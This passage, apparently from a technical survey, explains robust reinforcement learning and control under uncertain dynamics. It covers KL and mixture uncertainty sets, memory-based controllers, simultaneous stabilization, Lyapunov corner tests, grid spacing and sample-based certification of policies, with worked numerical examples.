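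If the probability may move to any state, the algorithm has to know the lowest value in the state space. In *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider this impractical in large state spaces for a closely related set, in which a fixed share of the probability may go anywhere. Methods with more structure can handle such sets. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) handle total variation balls in games with possibly infinitely many states. They describe each state and action by $d$ features, sample a carefully chosen finite subset and generalize from it. The number of samples they need depends on $d$ but not on the number of states.

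The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. To find the minimum over all $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le \delta$, choose any $\lambda > 0$ and define a tilted distribution

$$p_\lambda(s') = \frac{p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big],$$

which gives extra probability to next states with low values $V$. A divergence is never negative, so

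$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[V]}{\lambda} + \log Z_\lambda.$$

Since $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is at most $\delta$, every $q$ in the ball satisfies $\mathbb{E}_q[V] \ge -\lambda \log Z_\lambda - \lambda\delta$. The two sides are equal when $q$ is the tilted distribution whose divergence from $p$ is exactly $\delta$. The minimum is therefore

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_q[V] \;=\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{ -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\delta \Big\}.$$

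The right side replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number, $\lambda$. The expression is concave in $\lambda$, so any local maximum is global, and it uses only the nominal model. For example, let two next states with values 60 and 80 be equally likely, and let $\delta = 0.1$. The best $\lambda$ is about 21.2, and the minimum average is 65.6, compared with a nominal average of 70. The worst distribution raises the probability of the lower value from 0.5 to 0.72.

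*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study how many samples robust learning requires. When $\delta$ is smaller than both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and the smallest positive transition probability, robust learning takes about as many samples as ordinary learning. When $\delta$ is large enough, the adversary can pick any next state that the nominal model can reach, so the policy must handle the worst possible path. In the two-state example, this happens at $\delta = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. These results allow infinitely many models, but they don't extend to infinitely many states because the sample counts grow in proportion to the number of states and actions.

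A Kullback-Leibler ball can't represent an unknown arm length in a simulator without noise. Such a simulator always produces the same next state for a given state and torque. The ball can only reweight next states that the nominal model produces, so it contains only the nominal model, whatever its radius. A longer arm leads to a slightly different next state, which has probability zero under the nominal model. The total variation distance between the two models is therefore 1, the maximum, as it is for any other model with a different next state. Adding noise to the simulator would make both Kullback-Leibler and total variation balls more useful, but the radius needed to include the longer arm would then depend on the noise as well as on the arm.

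An *integral probability metric* measures distance by how much the averages of certain chosen functions differ between two distributions. Zhou and colleagues use a linear critic $V_w(s) = w^\top \psi(s)$, where $\psi(s)$ is a vector of $d$ features whose first entry is always 1. Their distance between $q$ and $p$ is the distance between the average features under each. Within the ball, the average features can shift by a vector of length at most $\delta$, whose first entry is zero because the average of 1 is always 1. The most harmful shift points directly against the remaining critic weights $w_{2:d}$, which gives

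$$\min_q \mathbb{E}_q[V_w] = \mathbb{E}_p[V_w] - \delta\,\|w_{2:d}\|.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.02 and the norm is 20, the worst case is 0.4 below the nominal value. The formula allows negative probabilities, which can only enlarge the set, so the computed worst case may be too low but never too high.

This ball can include a longer arm even in a simulator without noise, because similar next states have similar features. It also includes shifts that no arm could produce. For neural-network critics, Zhou and colleagues replace the exact formula with a penalty on the network's parameters.

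They also propose a set defined through sampling. The simulator draws two next states from the nominal model, with values $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the algorithm uses the estimate $\frac{1}{2}(V_1+V_2) - \delta|V_1 - V_2|$. With values of 60 and 80 and $\delta = 0.2$, the estimate is 66. Their convergence condition for linear critics requires $\delta$ to be below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this limit is about 0.005, which would lower the estimate by only 0.1 from the average of 70. In a simulator without noise, the two draws would be identical and the correction would be zero.

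Zhou and colleagues report that their sets made policies more robust on three MuJoCo robots. Their policy also guided a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to its destination under adversarial perturbations that made ordinary policies fail.

### Mixtures of listed models

A finite list also covers an infinite set of mixtures. Let $P_1, \dots, P_K$ be the listed models' next-state distributions for one state and action, and allow every mixture $\sum_k w_k P_k$ whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For any such mixture,

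$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[V] \;\ge\; \min_k \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[V],$$

and the two sides are equal when all the weight is on the worst model. The one-step minimum over all mixtures therefore lies at one of the $K$ models, and Robust MPO's worst-case critic target covers the mixtures at no extra cost.

A list with only the 0.8-metre and 1.2-metre arms does not cover the lengths in between. In an equal mixture of the two, a coin toss at each time step decides whether the arm is 0.8 or 1.2 metres long, so the mixture does not behave like a 1-metre arm. Similarly, a payload with a mass halfway between two values does not behave like a random choice between a light payload and a heavy one at each step.

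Suppose a parameter $\theta$ determines the next state exactly, so that the next state is $\theta$ itself, and suppose the value of a state is $(\theta - 0.5)^2$. The list contains the models $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, each with a value of 0.25. A mixture with weight $w$ on the second model has a value of

$$(1-w) \times 0.25 + w \times 0.25 = 0.25,$$

whatever $w$ is. But the model $\theta = 0.5$ leads to a state with a value of 0. The worst model in the range lies exactly halfway between the listed ones, and no mixture of them comes anywhere near its value.

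The size of this error depends on how the value function curves. If the value were $1 - (\theta-0.5)^2$, both ends would score 0.75 and the midpoint would score 1, so the two-model list would find the true minimum. In general, if the value's second derivative is at most $c$ between two next states a distance $d$ apart, every state between them is worth at least the lower of their two values minus $cd^2/8$. In the first example, $c = 2$ and $d = 1$, so the error can be at most 0.25, which equals the actual error.

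Short time steps keep $d$ small. If the next states were 0.01 apart, the limit would be 0.000025 per step, or about 0.0025 over a discounted episode at $\gamma = 0.99$. Two arms could then represent the whole range quite well, as long as intermediate lengths led to intermediate next states. This argument fails where the value changes abruptly, such as where a walking robot's foot either clears a step or catches on it.

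### A mixture method for continuous states

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete training method on mixture sets. The method allows infinitely many states but requires finitely many actions and $K$ listed models, which the paper calls generating kernels. At each state, the adversary chooses the mixture weights without seeing the controller's action. The algorithm needs only samples from the $K$ models, so it does not have to store their transition probabilities.

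To evaluate a policy, the method holds the adversary's weights fixed and trains a linear critic to estimate the return for each combination of state, action and model. The adversary then shifts weight at each state towards models with low estimates. If the adversary can choose any mixture of models, this update is an exponential rule like that of Chen and colleagues, but with separate weights for each state. The algorithm computes these weights only for the states it visits, so it doesn't need an infinite table. After many repetitions, the weighted average of the estimates approaches the policy's worst-case return.

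To improve the policy at a state, the method treats the estimates there as the payoff table of a zero-sum game, with actions as rows and models as columns. It then solves the game approximately to get a new policy, which may choose actions at random.

Holding the adversary fixed during each critic update matters because a linear critic can diverge if it takes the minimum inside its own target. Earlier methods prevented divergence by restricting the discount factor or the size of the uncertainty set, as in the limit of 0.005 above, but Li and colleagues need no such restriction.

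With high probability, the method finds a policy whose worst-case return, averaged over starting states, is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. No method can improve on this rate, because ordinary reinforcement learning already requires it. The number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of models.

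However, the critic's features limit the accuracy. The theorem applies only if $\epsilon$ is at least

$$\frac{128\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the largest error of the linear critic after ideal training, and $D \ge 1$ measures how far the states visited can differ from the starting distribution. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is at least 128 million. To guarantee a return within 1 point of the optimum on a scale of 100, the critic's features would have to be accurate to better than a hundred-millionth of a point. The theorem establishes the rate at which errors shrink, but it doesn't give a useful accuracy guarantee for a robot.

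Li and colleagues suggest two ways to apply the method to continuous parameters. One is for an inventory problem in which customer demand follows a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate. They propose listing a few rates, such as those for low, normal and peak seasons, and describe the result as robust "in some sense" to every rate in the range. Mixing demand rates is again different from interpolating between them. With an average demand of 6 units, demand is exactly 6 on 16 per cent of days. An equal mixture of days with average demands of 2 and 10 has the same overall average, but demand is exactly 6 on fewer than 4 per cent of days. If the value falls more and more steeply as demand moves away from the planned level, the worst rate is at one end of the range and the list is adequate. With other value functions, the worst rate may lie between the ends.

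The other proposal considers a drone in gusty wind. The wind changes at every step, and its nominal distribution comes from weather records. The adversary may choose any distribution whose divergence from the nominal one stays within a limit. Li and colleagues draw $K$ wind conditions from the nominal distribution and let the adversary reweight them. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the $K$ needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of wind parameters.

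This set suits wind because gusts vary at random, so a mixture of wind conditions is realistic. The mass of the drone's payload is unknown but stays the same during a flight, so a mixture of masses describes a payload that doesn't exist. A continuous range of masses or lengths generally isn't a set of mixtures, and Li and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to sets that depend nonlinearly on the listed models.

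## One policy for every model: fixed models, switching models and memory

A finite list makes the worst model easy to find, but it doesn't ensure that any policy of the chosen type can handle every model on the list. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with only two models. The state is a single number, and

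$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad a \in \{-1.1,\; 1.1\}.$$

Without control, the state grows in magnitude by 10 per cent at every step in both models. It keeps its sign if $a = 1.1$ and changes sign at every step if $a = -1.1$.

A memoryless linear controller $u_t = k x_t$ multiplies the state by $a + k$ at every step, so the state decays to zero only if $|a + k| < 1$. The gain $k$ must therefore be between $-2.1$ and $-0.1$ when $a = 1.1$, and between $0.1$ and $2.1$ when $a = -1.1$. No gain satisfies both conditions, so longer training cannot find one.

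A controller that remembers one earlier state can handle both models. With $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, the system becomes $x_{t+1} = a x_t - 0.21 x_{t-1}$, and its solutions are combinations of powers $z^t$, where

$$z^2 - a z + 0.21 = 0.$$

For $a = 1.1$ the roots are 0.854 and 0.246, and for $a = -1.1$ they are $-0.854$ and $-0.246$. All four have absolute value below 1, so the state shrinks towards zero on both models.

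The same controller stabilizes the system for every fixed $a$ between $-1.21$ and $1.21$. The two roots always multiply to 0.21, so a complex pair has magnitude 0.46, below the stability limit of 1. A real root reaches 1 only when $1 - a + 0.21 = 0$, or $a = 1.21$. By symmetry, a real root reaches $-1$ only at $a = -1.21$.

Two steps of the uncontrolled system multiply the state by $a^2$, which is positive for either sign of $a$, so the next state tends to have the same sign as the remembered one. Pushing against the remembered state is therefore the right direction on both models, and the controller does this without identifying the sign of $a$.

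### When the model switches

That argument needs $a$ to keep its sign for two steps. Fujinami and colleagues consider only fixed models, but the switching case is easy to work out. If $a$ is 1.1 at one step and $-1.1$ at the next, two steps of the controlled system give

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+2} \\ x_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.42 & 0.231 \\ 1.1 & -0.21 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ x_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

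This matrix has an eigenvalue of about $-1.60$, so the state grows by 60 per cent every two steps, compared with 21 per cent without control. The controller stabilizes each model on the list when that model stays fixed, but performs worse than no control when the two alternate.

The controlled system is still unstable if the sign flips every three steps, but the state decays to zero if it flips every four steps or less often.

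No controller, with or without memory, can stabilise the state under arbitrary switching between these two models. An adversary that sees the state and the push can always choose the sign of $a$ so that the push moves the state further from zero, giving $|x_{t+1}| = 1.1\,|x_t| + |u_t|$. Any push makes the worst-case next state larger, so the best policy against this adversary is to do nothing and let the state grow by 10 per cent a step.

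Robust MPO optimizes against this adversary because it takes a new minimum over the list at every step, after the state and action are known. With two models and 100 steps, the per-step minimum allows $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) model sequences. On this example, an accurate worst-case critic would assign the highest value to doing nothing in every state, even if the policy could remember past states. The guarantee remains valid for fixed models, since the sequences include those that never switch models, but it is far too pessimistic.

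The enlargement has little effect when one model is the worst in almost every state. For example, if the longest pendulum is nearly always the hardest to hold, the adversary gains almost nothing by switching. In the two-model example, the worst model changes whenever the push changes sign, and the enlargement makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

### When fixed and switching models agree

For memoryless policies and rectangular sets, the best worst-case return is the same whether the model stays fixed or switches. Zouitine and colleagues use this result, which goes back to Iyengar, to justify training against fixed models only. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explain why it holds. Once a memoryless policy is chosen, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the permitted next-state distributions. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that needs no memory,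 so the adversary can do just as well by making the same choice every time a given state and action recur. These choices form one fixed model, and rectangularity ensures that this model belongs to the set.

Without rectangularity, the uncertainty set may not contain the assembled model. The notes give an example with two states and a single action, so the policy has nothing to decide. The reward is 1 whenever the system stays where it is. One model sends both states to the first state, and the other sends both to the second. If the system starts in the first state and the discount factor is 0.99, the return is 100 when the first model applies throughout and 99 when the second does. An adversary can move the system at every step by alternating between the models, which reduces the return to zero. The smallest rectangular set containing both models also contains one in which each state leads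 to the other, and the return on that fixed model is also zero.

A finite list of whole models is rarely rectangular. Zouitine and colleagues point out that this is true even when the models are drawn from a rectangular set.

The notes also distinguish adversaries by what they observe before they choose. If the adversary sees the current state but not the action, a weaker form of rectangularity is enough: its choices must be independent across states but may be linked across actions in the same state. If the adversary must commit to a whole model before it sees the state, and the set is not rectangular, the policy may need to keep track of at least the time step. In one small example, a policy that changes its probabilities after the first step guarantees 0.3125, while the best policy with fixed probabilities guarantees 0.30.

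Non-rectangular sets are also awkward to compute with. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the two rectangular forms are the only ones for which a Bellman-type recursion gives the worst-case return whatever the rewards are. Some other sets work when the reward does not depend on the next state, but then some rectangular set gives the same answers. So a critic that bootstraps from one step to the next, as Robust MPO's does, cannot in general compute the worst case over fixed models.

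With a finite list of models, a simple way to avoid this problem for a given policy is to run it on each model for whole episodes and compare the returns. Finding the best policy is harder. Zouitine and colleagues note that the best policy may need memory when the model is fixed, and that finding it is NP-hard.

### Three linear systems

In control engineering, *simultaneous stabilization* means finding one controller that stabilizes every system on a list. The list may be short because a system has only a few operating modes. A review of Blondel's *Simultaneous stabilization of linear systems* (1994) mentions a machine with normal and failed modes, and an aircraft that takes off, cruises and lands.

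A complete test for whether one controller can stabilize two linear systems has existed since the 1980s. Blondel and Gevers (1993), in *Simultaneous Stabilizability of 3 Linear-systems Is Rationally Undecidable*, proved that the same question for three systems is "rationally undecidable". This means that no finite formula in the systems' coefficients gives a necessary and sufficient condition if it uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, "and", "or", and comparisons such as "equal to" and "greater than". The controllers considered are linear and do not change over time, but they can have any amount of memory.

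Bertilsson and Blondel (1996), in *Transcendence in Simultaneous Stabilization*, extended the result to idealized computers that work with exact real numbers and can also find the roots of polynomials. Such a computer can confirm that a controller exists by trying controllers with more and more memory until one works. If none exists, this search never ends, and no other method on these computers can recognize every such case. The question becomes decidable if the controller's memory has a fixed limit, although the computation may be very involved. Bertilsson and Blondel concede that the negative result therefore matters less in practice, where engineers can implement only controllers with limited memory.

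Their proof uses the same scalar systems as the example above. A single linear controller can stabilize any two of them, such as $a = -10$ and $a = 10$. Adding a third can make this impossible, even if it is as easy to control as $a = 0$, which returns to zero in one step without any control. For the list $-\alpha, 0, \alpha$, a common linear controller exists only if $\alpha$ is below about 4.377 (exactly $\Gamma(1/4)^4/(4\pi^2)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function).

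If the controller observes only part of the state, deciding whether one controller stabilizes every model can also be computationally intractable. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *NP-Hardness of Some Linear Control Design Problems*, proved that simultaneous stabilization by output feedback is NP-hard.

### How memory identifies the model

All these impossibility results concern linear controllers. In another example from Fujinami and colleagues, no linear controller can stabilize both models, even with unlimited memory. The system is $x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t + w_t$, where $b$ is $-1.1$ or $1.1$ and $w_t$ is random noise, which resembles a motor that may be wired backwards. For any linear controller, the polynomial whose roots determine stability is positive for large arguments on both models. At the argument 1, its values on the two models have opposite signs or are both zero. On at least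 one model, the polynomial therefore has a root of 1 or more, so the system is not stable.

A nonlinear policy with memory can solve this problem by applying a test input and observing how the state moves. An input of $u = 3$ moves the state by 3.3 in one direction or the other, plus noise. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the direction of the movement gives the correct sign of $b$ with a probability of 99.95 per cent. The policy can then apply a gain that suits that sign.

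A policy can infer the pendulum's length in the same way, by remembering recent angles and torques and estimating the length from how the arm responded. Engineers often use recurrent neural networks for this, which pass a summary of past observations from step to step (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*). The best action depends on the model, so training rewards policies that identify it, and nobody has to program the identification.

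In a game from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, we can calculate exactly how much memory helps. The policy presses one of two buttons each round. On one model, the left button leads to a state worth 1 and the right to a state worth 0. On the other, the buttons are swapped. Each round takes two steps, and the discount factor is again 0.99.

| Policy | Model fixed | Model may switch |
|---|---|---|
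| Best without memory | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Best with memory | 49.3 | 24.9 |

Without memory, the best policy tosses a coin in every round. With memory, it tosses a coin once, sees which state follows, and presses the winning button from then on. Its return is close to 49.7, the best possible when the model is known in advance. If the model may switch, past rounds don't help predict the next one, so tossing a coin in every round is again the best choice.

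Adding a mixture of the models as another fixed model can greatly lower the guaranteed return, whereas the one-step minimum already covers mixtures with no further loss. Suppose the designer adds a third fixed model to the game, the equal mixture in which either button leads to the good state half the time. No policy can average more than half a point a round on that model, and the guaranteed return with memory falls from 49.3 to 24.9.

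Identifying the model during an episode can worsen control, because the push that reveals the most about the model may not be the one that controls it best. Control theorists have studied this trade-off as *dual control* since the 1960s. Finding the best policy is generally intractable, so Fujinami and colleagues restrict the policy to a linear function of recent states.

### Training a linear controller with memory

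Their controller computes its action from the last $H$ states:

$$u_t = K_0 x_t + K_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + K_{H-1} x_{t-H+1}.$$

With $H = 1$ it is the memoryless controller from the earlier gradient theory, and with $H = 2$ it includes the controller that solves the $\pm 1.1$ example. Training works as before, except that it adjusts all the gains together.

Fujinami and colleagues prove that this converges to the best such controller for the sampled systems, under conditions much like those for memoryless controllers. The starting controller's average cost must also be at most eight times the lowest achievable. The standard proof requires noise in every direction, but with memory, noise enters only the newest of the remembered states. They therefore follow the system for $H$ steps at a time, so that noise reaches every remembered state.

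The theorem has an odd feature. More memory lets a controller stabilize systems that differ more, yet the theorem permits smaller differences as $H$ grows. The bound on the number of gradient steps deteriorates as well. It contains the factor

$$\left(\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} (32 H \bar J)^{h/2}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar J$ is the highest of the costs that the systems would have under their own best controllers. For the two systems with $a = \pm 1.1$ and unit penalties and noise, $\bar J$ is about 1.77, and the factor rises from roughly 136 at $H = 2$ to 7 billion at $H = 5$. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity condition doesn't capture what their own example shows. The proof covers lists of nearly identical systems, where memory is least needed.

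The training algorithm has no such restriction. It starts with $H = 1$ and uses the discounting method described earlier, which begins with scaled-down systems and gradually restores them. If the discount factor stops rising before it reaches 1, the algorithm adds one remembered state and starts again. In the main experiment, it trained on ten linearized pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5. Across that range, the effect of a given torque varies by a factor of up to 1,000. With short memories, the gains grew rapidly as the discount factor approached 1. The cost began to fall substantially only at $H = 5$, and training then converged.

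The paper also compares memory designs on the scalar system with $a = \pm 2$. One remembered state is not quite enough here, because with $H = 2$ the stability conditions require $|a| < 2$, whatever the gains. The controller with $H = 5$ reached a lower cost in fewer iterations than a more general linear controller, which also has to learn how to update an internal state. Given enough internal states, the general controller can represent everything the simple one can, but its training was unstable. The paper reports costs of 5.1 for the simple controller and 21.8 for the general one. The 5.1 cannot be an average cost on the scale that the paper defines, because unit noise and unit penalties imply a cost of at least 13 for any linear controller on this pair. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the simple controller is easier to train than of how much lower its cost is.

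### How much a policy with memory can lose

Chen and colleagues ask how far a policy trained by domain randomization can fall short on the real system. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over $M$ equally likely models, and that this policy may use the whole history of the episode. The real system is one of the $M$ models, but the policy isn't told which. The *gap* is the return of the best policy for the real system minus the return of the trained policy on that system. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the gap can be as large as $T$.

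Their main assumption is that mistakes are recoverable. On every model, some policy must be able to get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Without this, a single exploratory mistake could ruin the whole episode, and the gap can grow in proportion to $T$. With it, the gap for a finite list is at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3\, T \log(MT)}.$$

The loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If every pair of models differs clearly at some state and action, the policy can identify which model it faces and stop incurring loss from the uncertainty, and the bound grows only with powers of $\log T$. However, this second bound contains $1/\delta^4$, where $\delta$ is the smallest such difference between next-state distributions, so halving $\delta$ makes the bound at least 16 times as large.

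The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler one, so it doesn't need to analyse what the trained policy does. Chen and colleagues construct a simple policy that tests the informative states and actions, eliminates models that don't fit, and acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose this simple policy's gap is at most $C$ on every model. The trained policy has at least as high an average return, so its average gap is also at most $C$. No gap can be negative, so none of the trained policy's $M$ gaps can exceed $MC$. When models are hard to tell apart, the proof replaces elimination with a learning algorithm that acts as if the most favourable model still consistent with the data were the true one.

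This argument derives a guarantee for every model on the list from an average. Average and worst-case training conflict most when one fixed response must work for all models, as with the gentle and stiff pendulum policies. A policy that can quickly identify its model has less need to sacrifice performance on one model for another, but memory is essential for this. In the button game, a policy without memory loses half the available reward in every round, so its gap grows in proportion to $T$.

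The bound is less encouraging for a robot. With three models, $D = 50$ and the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, it falls below the trivial limit of $T$ only for episodes longer than about a million steps, whereas the Go2's training episodes lasted at most 1,000. Some loss is also unavoidable, since Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy there is a list of $M$ models on which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMT}$.

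An infinite set needs a further condition, because the chance of drawing exactly the real model is then zero. Chen and colleagues require the trained policy's return to vary smoothly among models near the real one. If a random draw lands within distance $\epsilon$ of the real model with probability $\nu$, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{D\sqrt{d\, T \log(T N)}}{\nu} + L\epsilon,$$

where $d$ and $N$ measure the complexity of the set and $L$ is the rate at which the return can change. A wide neighbourhood raises $\nu$ but also raises $L\epsilon$. With four uncertain properties, a neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each range multiplies the first term by 10,000. Without the smoothness condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $T$ even for sets with a simple linear structure.

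### Recognizing only the listed models

Both bounds assume that the real system is in the training set. A policy with memory may learn to identify which training model it is controlling, but if the real system is outside the set, any model it picks will be wrong.

In the scalar example, this can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a policy waits one step, calculates $a$ from the change in the state, picks whichever of $-1.1$ and $1.1$ is closer, and applies $u_t = -\hat{a} x_t$ from then on, where $\hat{a}$ is the value it picked. On either listed model, the state reaches zero one step later, and no policy can do better after the first step. On a real system with $a = 0.05$, the policy picks $1.1$ and multiplies the state by $-1.05$ at every step, although the state would have shrunk to zero without any control. The policy destabilizes the system in the same way for every $a$ between $-0.1$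 and $0.1$.

An algorithm that compares returns on only the two listed models would choose this policy, even though it fails, over the controller $u_t = -0.21 x_{t-1}$, which works across the entire range between them. On the listed models, that controller earns lower returns because it removes only about 15 per cent of the remaining error per step.

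## From sampled models to a continuous range

The policy that recognizes only $a = -1.1$ and $a = 1.1$ fails between them because it has to choose one of the two. A policy that makes no such choice can also pass on every tested model and fail in between. In the following invented system the controller is already in place, and a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 determines how the state changes:

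$$x_{t+1} = \big[(1-\theta)A_0 + \theta A_1\big]\,x_t, \qquad A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $\theta = 0$, the second number in the state feeds the first, but nothing feeds the second, so the state reaches zero in two steps. At $\theta = 1$, the roles are reversed. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, each number feeds the other. The spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue, is $2.2\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, and the system is stable only if this is below 1.

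| $\theta$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 0 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0 |

The system is unstable from about 0.29 to 0.71. Someone who tested 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would find four stable models and miss a failure that covers 42 per cent of the range.

Measuring performance would have given more warning than checking stability. If random noise of variance 1 enters both numbers at every step, the sum of their long-run variances is 6.8 at $\theta = 0$, 28 at 0.25 and about 700 at 0.29. The fourfold rise between the neighbouring test points 0 and 0.25 is a reason to test values between the other points.

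### When checking the corners is enough

Robust control offers conditions under which the end points do settle the matter. The best known uses a *quadratic Lyapunov function*, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where the matrix $P$ makes $V$ positive everywhere except at zero. $V$ works like a measure of energy: if it falls at every step, the state decays to zero. Suppose that one and the same $V$ falls under both $A_0$ and $A_1$. Because $V$ is convex,

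$$V\big((1-\theta)A_0x + \theta A_1x\big) \le (1-\theta)V(A_0x) + \theta V(A_1x) < V(x),$$

so it falls for every $\theta$ in between. The argument works for any number of corner matrices. (It averages the matrices themselves, which gives a genuine intermediate system, unlike the earlier mixtures that pick a model at random.)

No such function exists for the invented system, because the midpoint is unstable. With $V = x_1^2 + c\,x_2^2$, for example, $A_0$ requires $c$ above 4.84 and $A_1$ requires it below 0.21, so no $c$ works for both. If the entries were 0.9 instead of 2.2, $c = 1$ would work for both, and checking $A_0$ and $A_1$ would be enough to cover the whole range.

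The condition can rule out good controllers, because it also guarantees stability when $\theta$ changes at every step. The earlier controller $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$ stabilizes the system for every fixed $a$ between $-1.1$ and $1.1$, but not when $a$ alternates between those two values. It therefore has no common quadratic Lyapunov function and would fail the test even if the real system's $a$ never changed.

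The corners must also enclose the real models. Near upright, the pendulum's length determines both a gravity coefficient $g/\ell$, between 8.2 and 12.3, and a torque coefficient $1/(m\ell^2)$, between 0.69 and 1.56, so the real models lie on a curve. If a designer treats the coefficients as independent, one of the four corners combines the strongest gravity with the weakest torque. Stabilizing that corner requires a gain $K$ above 17.6, although no pendulum in the range needs more than 11.8. A triangle drawn closely around the curve, with its third corner where the tangents at the two ends meet, lowers the requirement to 11.8.

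### Grids and their spacing

A weighted average of a few matrices cannot describe a walking robot under a neural-network policy. Testing on a grid of parameter values requires the weaker assumption that the return changes by at most $L$ points per unit of the parameter. If the grid includes both ends of the range and has spacing $h$, every value lies within $h/2$ of a grid point, so the lowest return on the grid exceeds the true minimum by at most $Lh/2$.

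The gentle pendulum policy loses 55 points between 1.0 and 1.2 metres, an average of 275 points per metre. If the slope is never steeper than that, sampling nine lengths spaced 5 centimetres apart leaves an error of at most 6.9 points.

The grid soon becomes too large to simulate as parameters are added. Tanabe and colleagues used ten values per parameter, so their grids had 10 models for one parameter, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. At the same spacing, ten parameters would require ten billion models. Running one 1,000-step episode on every model would take about ten days at the 11 million steps per second that Genesis reached with simulated robot arms, and 14 years at the 22,000 steps per second it reached with stacks of falling cubes.

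The errors also add up across parameters. If the return can change at the rate $L$ in each of ten parameters, the possible error grows from $Lh/2$ to $5Lh$. Restoring the original accuracy requires a grid ten times finer in every direction, which has roughly $10^{20}$ models.

For a trained network, $L$ is usually unknown. Comparing neighbouring grid points gives a lower bound on $L$, but it can't rule out a steeper change between them.

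A fall can make the change arbitrarily steep. With a gain of 11 and enough damping, the pendulum stays upright for lengths up to 1.122 metres. Slightly longer arms settle at a lean, which passes the ten-degree limit at 1.128 metres. At that length, the settled arm's reward per step drops from nearly 1 to zero. Contact produces similar jumps. For example, a foot grips the floor as long as the friction coefficient exceeds the ratio of sideways to downward force, and starts to slide just below that ratio. No finite $L$ describes such a jump, so a grid gives no bound on what happens between the two points on either side of it.

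Linear-quadratic theory has the same problem. Nguyen-Le and Matni point out that the cost goes to infinity at the boundary between stable and unstable controllers, so no single smoothness bound holds for all controllers. They prove smoothness only for controllers whose average cost stays below a fixed level.

### Testing a finished policy on random models

Random sampling avoids the smoothness assumption by promising less. Suppose a finished policy fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of models, weighted by the distribution from which the tester draws. Each independent draw then passes with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $N$ pass with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Such a policy therefore slips through with probability at most $\beta$ if

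$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.000001$, this gives 1,375 models. The count is the same for one uncertain parameter or ten, and for a two-gain controller or a network with a million weights. Increasing the confidence by lowering $\beta$ to one in a trillion only doubles the count to 2,750, while reducing the failure share $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 raises it about tenfold, to 13,809.

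In the invented system, ten uniform draws of $\theta$ would all miss the unstable stretch only about once in 200 tries. The tester also doesn't need to set a pass mark in advance because, by the same argument, with confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of models have a return below the lowest sampled return.

The certificate covers 99 per cent of the test distribution, so it doesn't bound the worst case. The policy may do arbitrarily badly on the remaining 1 per cent. If 10,000 robots varied according to the test distribution, 100 of them could fall over without contradicting the certificate. It also doesn't apply to another distribution, even one over the same range. For example, if the failures occupy 1 per cent of the tested friction values and a customer's floor has one of those values, that customer's robot fails every time.

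Repeated testing weakens the certificate. If a designer retrains after each failed test and draws 1,375 new models every time, the probability of passing a bad policy within twenty attempts is up to 20 in a million. Reusing the old models is worse, since retraining can fit the policy to them.

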